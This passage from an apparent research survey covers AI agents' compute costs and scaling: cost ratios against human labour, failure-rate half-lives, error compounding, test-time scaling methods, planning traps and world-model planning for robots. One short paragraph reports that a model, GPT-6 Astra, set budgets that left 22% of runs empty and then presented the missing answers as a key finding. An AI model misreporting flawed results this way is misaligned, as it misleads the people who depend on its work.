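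The cap is a fraction of the human cost, so it rises with the length of the task. If human work costs $120 an hour, a cap of 1/32 allows $3.75 for a one-hour task and $30 for an eight-hour task. Woodruff's result is therefore consistent with a rapidly growing cost per task, but it counts against Ord's more specific claim that this cost is growing faster than the length of the task. The tightest caps also exclude some models, which leaves fewer data points for estimating a trend.

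### A large budget divided by a short horizon

Woodruff thinks Ord overestimates hourly costs because of how METR calculates a time horizon. METR fits a curve to results on tasks of many lengths, so a success on a four-hour task can raise a time horizon that is well under four hours. The budget has to be large enough for the four-hour task, but Ord divides all of it by the shorter time horizon.

A hypothetical agent always costs $10 for each hour the task would take a human, so it spends $16 on a 1.6-hour task and $40 on a four-hour task. Its 50% time horizon is 1.6 hours, but would be lower if a limited budget kept it from completing some of the four-hour tasks. The smallest budget per task that gives the full time horizon is therefore $40. Dividing $40 by 1.6 hours gives $25 an hour, although every task cost $10 an hour.

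Something similar happens in the real data. GPT-5's successful attempts at tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but under Ord's method it needs a budget of at least $10 to reach a time horizon in that range. For a task of an hour and a half, those amounts work out to about $0.86 and $6.67 an hour. As GPT-5's budget rose above $10, most of the growth in its time horizon came from successes on tasks of four to 16 hours.

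Across the models that Woodruff examined, this kind of calculation gave hourly costs 9 to 64 times higher than the median for successful attempts near the time horizon. That overstatement varies about sevenfold between models, which is enough to create or hide a trend among a handful of them. If it were the same for every model, the dollar figures would be wrong but Ord's trend would survive. The objection is weaker for the sweet spots, because Woodruff suspects that the same problem inflates them but didn't measure by how much.

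I find the objection to Ord's dollar figures convincing.

A company that caps an agent's spending at $40 pays only $16 if the agent finishes for that amount. But it also pays for failed attempts, which Woodruff's main figure leaves out.

### Failed attempts, prices and harnesses

Successful runs could understate the cost of tasks in general if agents succeed mainly on cheap ones, so Woodruff repeated the analysis at the 80% time horizon, where agents complete most tasks. Cost ratios were still well below 1 and showed no upward trend, although o1-preview and o1 were notably expensive. Including failed attempts raised the medians for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed attempts were also expensive, but changed most of the others very little.

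Failures could raise the cost ratio considerably. In a note on measures of agent ability, METR describes one that divides the average cost of an attempt by its chance of success. In a rough calculation with a 50% chance of success, a cost ratio of 3% becomes 6% if failures cost as much as successes, and 33% if they cost ten times as much. The agent would still be cheaper than a person in both cases.

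This measure assumes that an agent can simply try again until it succeeds, which often isn't true. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company might instead give the agent one attempt and hand its failures to a person. If c is the cost of the attempt, v the cost of checking it and p the chance of success, with both costs as fractions of the human cost, the expected total is

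c + v + (1 − p).

The agent saves money only if c + v is less than p. With c at 3% and p at 50%, checking could cost almost 47% as much as the human's work and the agent would still save money. With Ord's figure for o3, c is about 2.9, so the agent could not save money even if every attempt succeeded. The calculation assumes that failed attempts do no damage, but Ord points out that some are much worse than not trying.

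The human cost in the ratio is also uncertain, because METR's time estimates come mostly from contractors who are new to the work. METR thinks these estimates probably overstate how long an expert would need. If an engineer who knows the code takes a third of the time, a cost ratio of 3% becomes 9%.

Woodruff's cost estimates are approximate too. METR's data include only a total token count for most models, so Woodruff assumed that half the tokens were input and half output. Agents usually read far more than they write, and input tokens cost less, so this assumption could overstate costs. Woodruff compared the estimates with a few tasks for which METR had recorded exact costs and found them reasonable. Errors that affect older models more could still distort the trend. For example, OpenRouter's price for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was twice Anthropic's. Overstating an old model's costs makes a later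 rise look smaller, though a factor-of-two error is small compared with the gap between 3% and 100%.

METR also chooses a harness for each model, and some harnesses use many more tokens than others. Neither Ord nor Woodruff could hold the harness fixed, but Woodruff argues that differences between harnesses would have to change costs by a large multiple to hide a significant trend.

Harnesses affect Ord's curves in another way. In a comment on Greenblatt (2026), *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ord agreed with Greenblatt that METR's curves don't show the best performance possible at each budget. METR obtained them by cutting off attempts early, and an agent that expects to have $100 may not hurry to answer for $5.

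Even if each new model does better than the last at every budget, the hourly cost at the saturation point can rise, as Ord also suggested. Suppose that an old model levels off at one hour with a budget of $10, while a new one reaches two hours for $10 and levels off at four hours for $100. The hourly cost at saturation rises from $10 to $25, but users can still get two hours of work for $10. The hourly cost at the sweet spot must fall, though Ord suggested that it could rise too. A model with a longer time horizon at every budget has a lower hourly cost at every budget, so its lowest hourly cost must be lower.

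A higher hourly cost at the limit may therefore mean only that a new model can make use of more money. The higher cost becomes a problem for forecasts when models can reach the longest time horizons only by spending that much.

### How long high prices last

A new ability that is too expensive at first may not stay so. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a response to Ord's wider work on the cost of running models, estimates that the cost of a given level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold per year. On FrontierMath, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% accuracy in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold per year.

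At those rates, an agent that costs $350 an hour would match a $120 human wage in about six to eight months. But if hourly costs at the limit kept rising, the delay would grow with each generation. If they doubled every year while the cost of any given ability fell fivefold, the delay would lengthen by log 2 / log 5 ≈ 0.43 years, or about five months, each year. Epoch AI also cautions that costs may fall more slowly outside benchmarks, since small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do unusually well on benchmarks.

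### Where people become the better buy

In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed comparing agents and people by an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which both make the same amount of progress on a problem. The agent makes more progress than the human on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had already cut the training time to about 86 seconds. METR interviewed two frequent contributors and estimated from their answers that a further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. It then ran six agents, spending more than $10,000 in total, and found expenditure horizons between zero and about $3,000.

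GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. Their faster times were due to random variation and disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did make real improvements. However, METR estimates that $3,000 of human work buys an improvement of only about 1.2%, and at that rate people became more cost-effective than the models fairly early.

An agent that beats a person with a $1,000 budget won't necessarily beat a person with a $10,000 budget when it is run ten times. According to METR, this is because an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement. Once it has found those, further spending achieves little, while a person can continue to find others. This fits the general shape of Ord's curves, in which an agent's work becomes expensive near the limit of its ability, whether or not the hourly cost at that limit is rising between generations.

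Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most of these attempts, because the agents had constant access to four servers with powerful GPUs. Ord and Woodruff both counted only the cost of the model, which on work like this would understate an agent's full cost by a factor of roughly three to ten. METR thinks a more efficient setup would cost much less but would not change the expenditure horizons dramatically. A fair comparison with people would also include the cost of the experiments they run.

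The NanoGPT result comes from one very heavily optimized problem. The human costs are rough estimates, and METR doesn't know whether developers had trained the models on this problem.

### The bill for a real project

METR considers its time-horizon measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so its data are of little use for tasks that take people weeks or months. The published bill for the Bun rewrite gives some idea of what a much larger job costs.

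The $165,000 comes to about $28 an hour when spread over Sumner's estimate of three engineer-years, at 2,000 hours each. That is about 18% of METR's figure of $150 an hour for human labor, six times Woodruff's ratio of 3%.

The project suggests that agents can do some very large jobs for much less than people would charge, but one case isn't enough to show whether hourly costs rise with task length. Nobody paid a second team to do the same work by hand, so the human cost is a guess by someone who had just seen the agents succeed. Companies are also less likely to publish what they spent on a rewrite they abandoned. The AI cost excludes Sumner's time supervising the agents, though 11 eight-hour days at $150 an hour would add only about $13,000.

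A rewrite may not be one long task in METR's sense. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Much of the Bun project consisted of translating files and repairing errors that agents could handle separately. A low hourly cost on such a project may mostly reflect the cost of short tasks, and is weaker evidence of what work costs when each step depends on months of earlier decisions.

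## When does extra computation stop helping?

If each step of a task depends on the ones before it, one uncorrected mistake can ruin the whole attempt. An agent with spare compute can start again, but it will have to restart more often on longer tasks.

### The cost of starting again

Toby Ord proposed a simple model of this problem in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Suppose an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, where a minute means a minute of skilled human work. Its chance of success then halves over every stretch of a certain length, as the number of atoms in a radioactive sample does. If that half-life is H and the task has length T,

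chance of success = 2^(−T/H).

The half-life H is also the agent's 50% time horizon, because the agent succeeds half the time on a task of length H. An agent that keeps trying until it succeeds needs 2^(T/H) attempts on average for a task of length T.

| Length of task | Chance of success | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 half-life | 50% | 2 |
| 3 half-lives | 12.5% | 8 |
| 5 half-lives | 3.1% | 32 |
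| 10 half-lives | 0.1% | 1,024 |

An agent with a half-life of one hour would need about a thousand attempts at a 10-hour task and about a million at a 20-hour task. Each attempt at a longer task also takes more computation.

Detecting mistakes early reduces the expected work. If the agent can check for success only at the end of each attempt, a task of five half-lives takes an average of 32 × 5 = 160 half-lives of work. If it detects a fatal mistake immediately and restarts, the average is (H/ln 2)(2^(T/H) − 1), or about 45 half-lives. This average still grows exponentially with T. Checkpoints reduce the work much further, for the reason given in the discussion of tree search. If a reliable verifier checks each half-life of work and the agent returns to the last checkpoint after a failure, the average is ten half-lives.

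A better model also helps more than retrying. Doubling the half-life cuts the average number of attempts from 32 to fewer than six.

High reliability limits agents to short tasks for the same reason. In this model, an agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its half-life. Raising the success rate from 90% to 99%, or from 99% to 99.9%, means shortening the task by a factor of about ten. An agent with a two-hour half-life could reach 99% only on tasks of less than two minutes.

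### Does the failure rate fall during a task?

The constant-failure-rate model may underestimate success on long tasks. It implies that an agent's 80% time horizon is about a third of its 50% time horizon, but *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found it to be between a sixth and a quarter. Success rates therefore decline more gradually with task length than the model predicts.

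Later analyses fitted a curve of the form exp(−(t/s)^κ), in which the failure rate falls over time if κ is less than 1. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites Hamilton's estimate that κ is between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and near 0.37 for humans. Ord has since also concluded that agents' failure rates probably fall as a task goes on. At the leading models' κ values, a task five times as long as the 50% time horizon would take 6 to 19 attempts, instead of the 32 expected with a constant failure rate.

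But the same curve can appear even if the failure rate doesn't fall during any task. Suppose that an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and eight hours on the other half. It succeeds on 58% of one-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant failure rate, that figure would imply a success rate of about 1% on eight-hour tasks. The actual rate is 25%, because the agent still completes half of the tasks on which its half-life is eight hours. Anyone who looked only at the averages would think the agent's failure rate fell as it worked.

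Zhao proves that if the 80% time horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% time horizon, any curve of the kind METR fits could have come from failure rates that stay constant within each task or from rates that rise. More data of the same kind would not distinguish between the two.

The difference affects how many retries a task needs. In the example, half of the eight-hour tasks need two attempts per success and the other half need about 65,000, although the average success rate of 25% suggests four.

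Running the same agent on the same task several times can help separate the two explanations. If tasks of a given length were all equally hard, repeated runs would often have mixed results. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that 83% of sets of repeated runs in METR's data were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Tasks of similar length evidently differ a great deal in difficulty. A separate analysis that allowed for these differences found that failure rates rise during a task.

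That conclusion assumes that the beginning of a long task is no harder than the same work done as a short task. Zhao tested this assumption with two open reasoning models on generated tasks. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the steps that both versions shared. The longer lists in the longer tasks seemed to account for much of the drop. So a long task can be harder from its first step, and the true failure rate within METR's tasks remains unknown.

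### Small errors and how they spread

Another way to measure an agent's reliability is to count steps instead of minutes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from a model that performs each step correctly with probability p and never repairs a mistake. The number of steps it can complete with a success rate s is

ln(s) / ln(p).

A model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and raising its accuracy to 99.9% extends this to 693. That improvement of less than one percentage point would hardly show on a test of single questions, but it makes the feasible task ten times longer. A model that is right 99% of the time and repairs nine in ten of its errors also has an even chance of completing about 693 steps.

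Sinha and colleagues then measured how real models behave on a task that needs no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common five-letter words. On every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the two smallest models got the first turn right every time. But when it had to answer immediately, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

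Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model was on turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after 100 turns with a clean record, but errors in the record made them less accurate too. Language models learn to continue the patterns in a text, which may be why errors lead to more errors.

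Reasoning before each answer removed this effect. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were about as accurate on turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all right or all wrong. Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Without writing out its reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add two numbers from the dictionary. R1, a reasoning model built on it, managed about 200, and GPT-5 managed more than 1,000. Taking a majority vote among several answers helped only slightly.

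Some failures on long tasks therefore come from spending too little computation on each step. The task was artificial, though, and repeated a single operation. Deleting the earlier record also reduced the errors, but only because the running total was all the model needed to remember. An agent halfway through a software project cannot discard its history as easily.

### What repeated attempts would achieve anyway

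When a program can score every attempt, an agent can get better results with more time without learning anything, just by trying again and saving its best result. Knowing how much luck alone would improve the results helps to tell whether an agent is doing more than that.

Suppose that two contestants attempt the same task, that every attempt is an independent draw from the same range of scores, and that only each contestant's best score counts. One makes a attempts and the other makes b. Each of the a + b attempts is equally likely to be the best of all, so the first contestant wins with probability

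a / (a + b).

In the Elo system, a lead of D points gives odds of 10^(D/400) to 1. The odds here are a to b, so the first contestant's lead is 400 × log₁₀(a/b). Doubling the number of attempts adds about 120 points, and a tenfold increase adds 400. Repeated sampling therefore gives a straight line when Elo rating is plotted against compute on a logarithmic scale. The rating of an agent that learns from its earlier attempts should rise faster than that line, and the rating of one that keeps repeating the same ideas will rise more slowly.

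Researchers used this line to compare agents with people on AtCoder Heuristic Contest 014, a two-week programming contest from 2022. Contestants wrote programs that add dots to a grid by completing rectangles, with more points for dots far from the center. Nobody knows the best possible score. The researchers ran Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, with five 24-hour runs each. The agents could submit programs, see their scores and revise, and if an agent stopped early, the researchers resumed its session. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens.

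Both agents improved quickly in the first few hours but had leveled off by the end of the day, when they were gaining less than they would have from repeated sampling. The top human contestants started more slowly but kept improving for days, faster than the repeated-sampling baseline, and finished well ahead. Since people reached higher scores, the agents' plateau was not due to a limit on the possible score.

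The comparison has serious limits. It covers one contest, and the agents had 24 hours while the people had two weeks, so an agent might have improved later with more time. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. The researchers also picked the human contestants by their final standing, which favors people who improved late over those who led early and then got stuck.

### Making an agent keep going

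Li and colleagues tested agents that had to keep working without seeing a score. Their General AgentBench draws 496 long tasks from seven existing benchmarks for search, coding, reasoning and tool use. Unlike the original benchmarks, it gives an agent the tools for every kind of task at once. That change alone lowered the ten models' average scores by 7% to 31% compared with giving them only the relevant tools.

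For five of the models, Li and colleagues set a series of limits on how long the agent's record could grow. At each limit, the agent restarted the task and had to use the whole allowance. If it tried to finish early, the harness prompted it to continue. Accuracy usually rose at first and then leveled off or fell, though sometimes it fell from the start. As the limit increased, the agent's answers to individual tasks switched between right and wrong. Li and colleagues think the growing record interfered with answers the agent had already got right, and that chance differences between runs also played a part.

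In one detailed example, Qwen3-235B improved on search tasks with each increase in the token limit up to 112,000, but the results did not confirm a further gain at 128,000. The model may still have been improving, because running each of the 189 tasks only once at each limit could easily have missed a small gain.

They also tried two remedies on two of the models, in coding and tool use. In one, the agent summarized its progress before each turn. In the other, GPT-5 checked the work and gave the agent feedback on what to revise. This feedback raised scores, most clearly in coding, but accuracy still leveled off or fell at the larger limits.

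Making several attempts didn't solve the problem either, because the agents couldn't reliably pick out a correct answer. GPT-5 sometimes rejected a correct attempt even when it had only one to judge.

### Spending more only where the agent is unsure

Extra computation may also fail to help because the agent spreads it evenly over all its decisions, including ones that don't need it, such as clicking an obvious "submit" button. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* compares several ways of choosing each action for an agent built on the open model gpt-oss-120b. The simplest is the voting described earlier. On the WebArena-Lite test, voting among ten proposals did slightly better than using a single proposal but took almost ten times as many tokens.

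In another method, the model proposes five actions, then acts as an "arbiter" that compares them and chooses one. Several arbiters can also vote at each step. Success on WebArena-Lite reached 44.6% with ten arbiters but fell to 42.0% with twenty.

An arbiter can do harm when most proposals already agree. In one case, nine of ten proposals were the same, but the arbiter chose the tenth and the attempt failed. The success rate was 46.9% on tasks where the arbiter never overruled a strong majority and 35.0% on tasks where it did so at least once. Part of that difference may arise because arbiters overrule majorities more often on hard tasks.

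The method that did best, CATTS, calls the arbiter only when the proposals disagree. One version measures disagreement by how widely the votes are spread, and the other by the gap between the two most popular actions. If four of five votes go to one action and one to another, the gap is 60 percentage points and the agent will probably take the popular action. If the votes split two, two and one, the gap is zero and the arbiter decides.

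| How the agent chose each action | Success on WebArena-Lite | Tokens per task | Success on Online-Mind2Web | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the first proposal | 38.8% | 96,000 | 22.6% | 169,000 |
| Vote among five | 42.4% | 460,000 | 20.2% | 888,000 |
| Always call the arbiter | 42.8% | 442,000 | 27.4% | 960,000 |
| CATTS, by spread of votes | 45.5% | 409,000 | 32.0% | 922,000 |
| CATTS, by gap between the top two | 47.9% | 405,000 | 30.0% | 906,000 |

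CATTS did better than always calling the arbiter and used slightly fewer tokens. Its results in the table are for the best of several thresholds, which somewhat overstates its performance. Its average on WebArena-Lite over all the thresholds was 45.6%, still higher than voting or always calling the arbiter.

The savings are modest because CATTS still generates five proposals at every step, even when the step is easy. It uses more than four times as many tokens as an agent that takes the first proposal. An agent that could recognize an easy step before generating five proposals might save much more.

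### When more reasoning keeps choosing the same trap

An agent that judges each action only by how promising it looks now can be confident and still choose badly. Suppose one action earns 5 points and nothing afterward, while another earns 1 point and makes 20 available on the next step. An agent that always takes the higher immediate score will choose the first action, however carefully it calculates that score.

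In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that language models reasoning step by step choose each step by its immediate score. They prove that an agent choosing this way can do arbitrarily worse than the best plan. Beam search, which keeps several partial plans at once, has the same weakness. For any fixed number of partial plans, there is a problem where enough wrong first steps outscore the right one that the search discards it. Looking one step ahead is enough to solve some problems on which every such method fails.

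The argument was tested on questions that an agent answers by moving through a network of linked facts. A path to the answer always existed and the agent could see where each link led, so any failure came from how it chose links. The simplest strategy took the link that looked best. The others were beam search, a short lookahead, and FLARE, a form of Monte Carlo tree search that usually looks three steps ahead, takes one action and then plans again. The accuracy figures in the table are for CWQ, a set of complex questions, and are averaged over four models and two agent designs. The other columns combine several question sets. Traps are links that look good at first but lead to poor results.

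| Strategy | Accuracy on CWQ | Fell into a trap at the first step | Recovered after its first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-looking next step | 59.8% | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 63.3% | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Short lookahead | 66.5% | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 71.8% | 17.8% | 29.7% |

Beam search chose the traps more often than the simplest strategy did, even though it considered more possibilities. The differences in performance disappeared when Wang and colleagues forced every strategy to begin with the right link, and all the strategies failed when forced to begin with a trap.

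With larger token budgets, taking the best-looking step gained almost nothing, and beam search and short lookahead soon leveled off, while FLARE kept improving. FLARE uses tokens efficiently partly because a language model first narrows down the links worth exploring. Without that filter, it needed about 61,000 tokens instead of 21,000 to reach similar accuracy.

These results show that lookahead helps an agent that lacks it, but they don't show that language models can't plan by reasoning. The proofs assume that the agent's scores carry no reliable information about the future. A model that writes "this link looks good, but it leads to a dead end" is using such information, and a good value function would include it in the score. In a test of household tasks, FLARE succeeded 77.8% of the time, while a model trained with reinforcement learning that reasoned before acting reached 77.4% without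 an explicit search tree. The experiments on linked facts also used older models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o.

An agent that looks only a few steps ahead needs less computation but can miss larger rewards that come later. If it must choose between 5 points now and 20 points four steps later, an agent that looks three steps ahead will take the 5. Looking further ahead requires exponentially more computation unless something narrows the choices, and an agent that has to predict the results of its actions may get them wrong.

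### Why other studies found large gains

Feedback partly explains why larger budgets helped a lot in other studies but not in these. In *EdgeBench*, agents could submit their work for scoring throughout a 12-hour run, and their scores kept rising. The agents in General AgentBench normally received no such scores. METR also noted in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that agents struggled in environments without clear feedback loops. But feedback isn't sufficient, since scores in the rectangle contest still leveled off even though the agents could see them.

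Results also depend on how a study counts success. The AI Security Institute counts any right answer an agent has given, so its curves can't fall. Scores on General AgentBench can fall, because an agent may replace a right answer with a wrong one. A good verifier would let the agent keep the right answer, so some of the apparent limit on reasoning is a failure to recognize right answers.

Even without a perfect verifier, how an agent selects and revises its work can affect its performance. *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (2025) reports that parallel attempts improved performance, that comparing all the candidates together worked better than other ways of choosing, and that more varied attempts helped. For an agent revising a single attempt, knowing when to revise was important. An agent that has to reconsider every answer has more chances to replace a correct answer with a wrong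 one.

Memory is harder to compare across studies. General AgentBench let the record grow to a set limit, while the AI Security Institute's agents compacted theirs and carried on. The budgets look very different, but an agent that adds 1,000 tokens per turn would read about 8 million tokens in total by the time its record reached 128,000. The two groups may therefore have tested similar amounts of computation with different amounts of old text in the model's context. Sinha and colleagues showed that old text can do harm, but it can also hold what the agent has learned. In *EdgeBench*, one continuous 12-hour run beat the best of six two-hour runs, the opposite of what the end of the rectangle contest would suggest.

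The studies also used different models. The newest in General AgentBench were from the generation of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the web experiments relied mainly on gpt-oss-120b. The AI Security Institute found that more recent models could use larger budgets on several kinds of task. Because the studies differ in feedback, scoring, memory and models, they cannot show how much each contributes. The best controlled evidence comes from the experiment that held the model and tasks fixed and had GPT-5 check the agents' work. It suggests that better feedback improves an agent's performance but does not guarantee that the agent can use an ever larger budget.

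### Current models on ordinary work

Office tasks seldom provide a score for each draft. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) describes how six models performed on tasks from Epoch AI's daily work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models had trouble picking out the most important findings, and they tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts. A larger compute budget does little for an agent that doesn't try to improve on its first attempt.

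*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a mistake GPT-6 Astra made in an earlier round of the test, which covered 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). While running a small experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. A larger budget for those models would have fixed the experiment, but GPT-6 Astra first had to notice that the budget was the problem.

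## What does it cost to simulate the world before acting?

An agent that simulates its actions before taking them uses computation for each simulated step. The amount depends on what the simulator has to predict.

A physics engine is a program in which people have written down the laws of motion. Given the position, speed, mass and shape of every object, it calculates where each will be a moment later. MuJoCo, which robotics researchers often use, can compute one such step for a simple robot in well under a millisecond on an ordinary processor. But each step covers a few thousandths of a second, so a quarter of a second of motion may take 100 steps. The engine is also only as accurate as its description of the scene. Someone has to write that description, and a real robot rarely has measurements of how heavy or slippery a cup is.

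A compact latent model, trained on recorded experience, compresses camera images into a list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how an action will change those numbers. MuZero works roughly this way, and so does Dreamer, a series of programs that mainly use their model to train a policy. Looking ahead takes little computation because the model doesn't have to render the scene, but the latent state may omit a detail that matters.

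A video-generating model predicts the picture itself. Many such models use diffusion, which makes each prediction by starting from random noise and removing it over several runs of a large network. These models can learn from huge collections of ordinary video, and people can watch their predictions. Much of the computation goes into details that don't affect the plan, such as the grain of a table.

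In software environments, a language model can use its general knowledge of websites and programs to predict which page a click will open or what a command will output. However, generating each prediction may take seconds.

Language models can also make rough predictions about physical events. In *Learning from Trials and Errors*, Hong, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 a description of each scene, including the objects' sizes, and had it write household tasks for a robot and predict which actions would fail. When they ran the tasks in a physics simulator, the results matched GPT-5's predictions 85% of the time.

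### Planning by sampling

Agents often plan physical actions with model-predictive control. The agent plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first action or the first few, observes the result and plans again. Frequent replanning keeps a small error in one plan from spoiling the whole task.

A robot arm can move by any amount in any direction, so the planner has no short list of actions to branch on. The cross-entropy method samples action sequences instead. For example, the planner might draw 500 random sequences of ten actions. It simulates each one and scores it by how close the final state comes to the goal. It keeps the best 50, calculates the average and spread of their actions, and draws 500 new sequences from that narrower range. After five rounds, the robot carries out the first action of the best sequence, and planning starts again.

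This takes

5 rounds × 500 sequences × 10 steps = 25,000 model steps

for a single action. At one millisecond each, they take 25 seconds in sequence. A robot that acts ten times a second has only 0.1 seconds.

Parallel hardware can make up much of the difference, because the 500 sequences in a round don't depend on one another. But each step in a sequence depends on the step before, and each round depends on the one before. So 5 × 10 = 50 steps must run in order, which takes 0.05 seconds at one millisecond each. If a step takes longer than two milliseconds, the robot will miss its deadline however many chips it has.

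The planner can also start from the unused part of its previous plan, so it may need fewer rounds. Or the robot can carry out several actions before planning again, at the risk of acting on an outdated plan.

With a fixed number of samples, the work grows in proportion to the planning horizon, whereas a full search tree grows exponentially, because the planner leaves most of the possibilities unexamined. If half of the possible actions at each step are acceptable, about one random ten-step sequence in 1,000 is acceptable throughout, so 500 samples may well include one. For 20 steps, about one sequence in a million is acceptable. Later rounds of sampling can still find a good sequence if the scores reward partial progress, but they may fail if the robot has to move away from the goal first, for example to get around a wall.

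### Latent models against video models

V-JEPA 2-AC, a latent model from Meta, plans robot movements toward a user-supplied goal image. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran, Bardes and colleagues compared it with Cosmos, Nvidia's video-generating model, on a real robot arm. Both planned by the cross-entropy method, with ten rounds and a planning horizon of one step. V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds per action with 800 candidate actions per round, while Cosmos took four minutes with 80. That is about 2 milliseconds per prediction for V-JEPA 2-AC and 300 for Cosmos.

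The faster model was also more successful. The robot picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts with V-JEPA 2-AC and in none with Cosmos. But 16 seconds is far too slow for catching a falling cup, and the researchers had to supply images of the intermediate stages as well as the goal. Those images served as subgoals, which make a long search manageable.

This comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from predicting a latent state instead of a picture. Song, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *LaLa-World* that the two models also differed in size, training data and the form in which they received actions.

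LaLa-World is a latent model that takes actions as text, such as "move 2 left and 4 up", so a single model can learn from several simulated environments, recordings of real robots, and ordinary images and videos. It averaged 72.1% success on five simulated tasks, compared with 64.6% for the best earlier method, which needs a separate model for each environment. In a simulated kitchen that was not in its training data, it succeeded in 40.6% of reaching attempts, compared with 15.6% for V-JEPA 2-AC. V-JEPA 2-AC scored slightly higher, 42.9 to 40.2, at matching movements recorded from real robots. Song and colleagues did not test LaLa-World on a real robot, and its planning horizon never exceeded six steps.

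For a fairer comparison with video generation, they trained a diffusion model of about the same size on the same data, with the same image encoder.

| Model | Average planning score | Planning time relative to LaLa-World |
|---|---|---|
| LaLa-World | 59.4 | 1 |
| Diffusion, one pass per prediction | 40.4 | 2.9 |
| Diffusion, five passes per prediction | 48.0 | 13.9 |

LaLa-World also needed two hours of training to match what the five-pass diffusion model achieved in twelve. The diffusion model was slow even though it didn't have to produce finished pictures during planning, and a fuller video generator would probably be slower still. But the diffusion model's score rose by more than seven points between one pass and five, and might have kept rising with more. Song and colleagues didn't try 50 passes, which they estimate would have taken 25 days on eight Nvidia H100 chips.

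### Letting a language model propose the plans

Most sequences that the cross-entropy method tries are poor, especially in the first round. A language model can use general knowledge to propose better ones. Song and colleagues showed Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra pictures of the starting point and the goal and had them write candidate plans. LaLa-World simulated each plan and returned one number, the predicted distance from the goal, which the language models used to revise their plans.

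The table gives success rates, with the number of simulated rollouts per task in parentheses. The last row instead gives a score out of 80 for how closely the planned movement matches the recorded one.

| Task | Cross-entropy method | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get past a wall | 95.8% (9,000) | 100.0% (90) | 91.3% (8) |
| Push a ball through a maze | 56.2% (9,000) | 31.2% (90) | 26.1% (24) |
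| Reach in a simulated kitchen | 40.6% (54,000) | 53.1% (80) | 17.4% (96) |
| Match a recorded robot movement | 40.2 (4,500) | 36.2 (40) | 44.7 (48) |

The language models needed at most about a hundredth as many rollouts. They did well at getting past a wall, where the general route matters most, and badly in the maze, where the planner has to choose exact forces. Claude's lead in the kitchen could easily be due to chance, since the sampling method's result there has a standard error of almost nine points. The two models also had different numbers of proposals and rounds, so the table is not a fair comparison between them.

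The rollout counts leave out the computation that the language models used to write their plans, so 99% fewer rollouts does not mean 99% less total computation. Using a language model to reduce rollouts makes the most sense when each rollout takes a lot of computation, as with a video model.

Exact numbers matter much more for some tasks than for others. In another test, Song and colleagues replaced the numbers in the descriptions that LaLa-World received with words such as "slightly" and "far". Success at getting past the wall fell from 95.8% to 83.3%, while success on Push-T, which requires pushing a T-shaped block into an exact position, fell from 81.2% to 4.2%.

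### How much of the past to remember

A simulator often needs information about what happened earlier as well as what is visible now. If a robot puts a cup in a cupboard and closes the door, the current image no longer shows where the cup is.

DreamerV3 keeps a memory of fixed size and updates it at every step, so a step takes the same amount of computation after an hour as after a second. But the fixed size also means that new information can displace old information that the agent later needs.

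A model that uses attention can instead keep the whole history and look up whatever is relevant. The total amount it reads then grows roughly with the square of the history's length, as it does for a language-model agent that rereads its record.

Planning widens the memory gap between attention models and models with a fixed-size memory because the simulator has to follow many futures at once. Suppose that an attention model represents each video frame with 200 tokens and stores 10 kilobytes for each token. A history of 1,000 frames takes up 2 gigabytes, which all the imagined futures can share. But simulating 500 futures, each ten frames long, takes another 10 gigabytes in total. If a model with a fixed-size memory stores 20 kilobytes for each future, all 500 take up only 10 megabytes.

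Many systems reduce computation by attending only to recent history. LaLa-World, for example, trained on at most three past frames at a time. A model like this can't use anything that happened before its window, such as a cupboard door closing.

### Simulating web pages and tool calls

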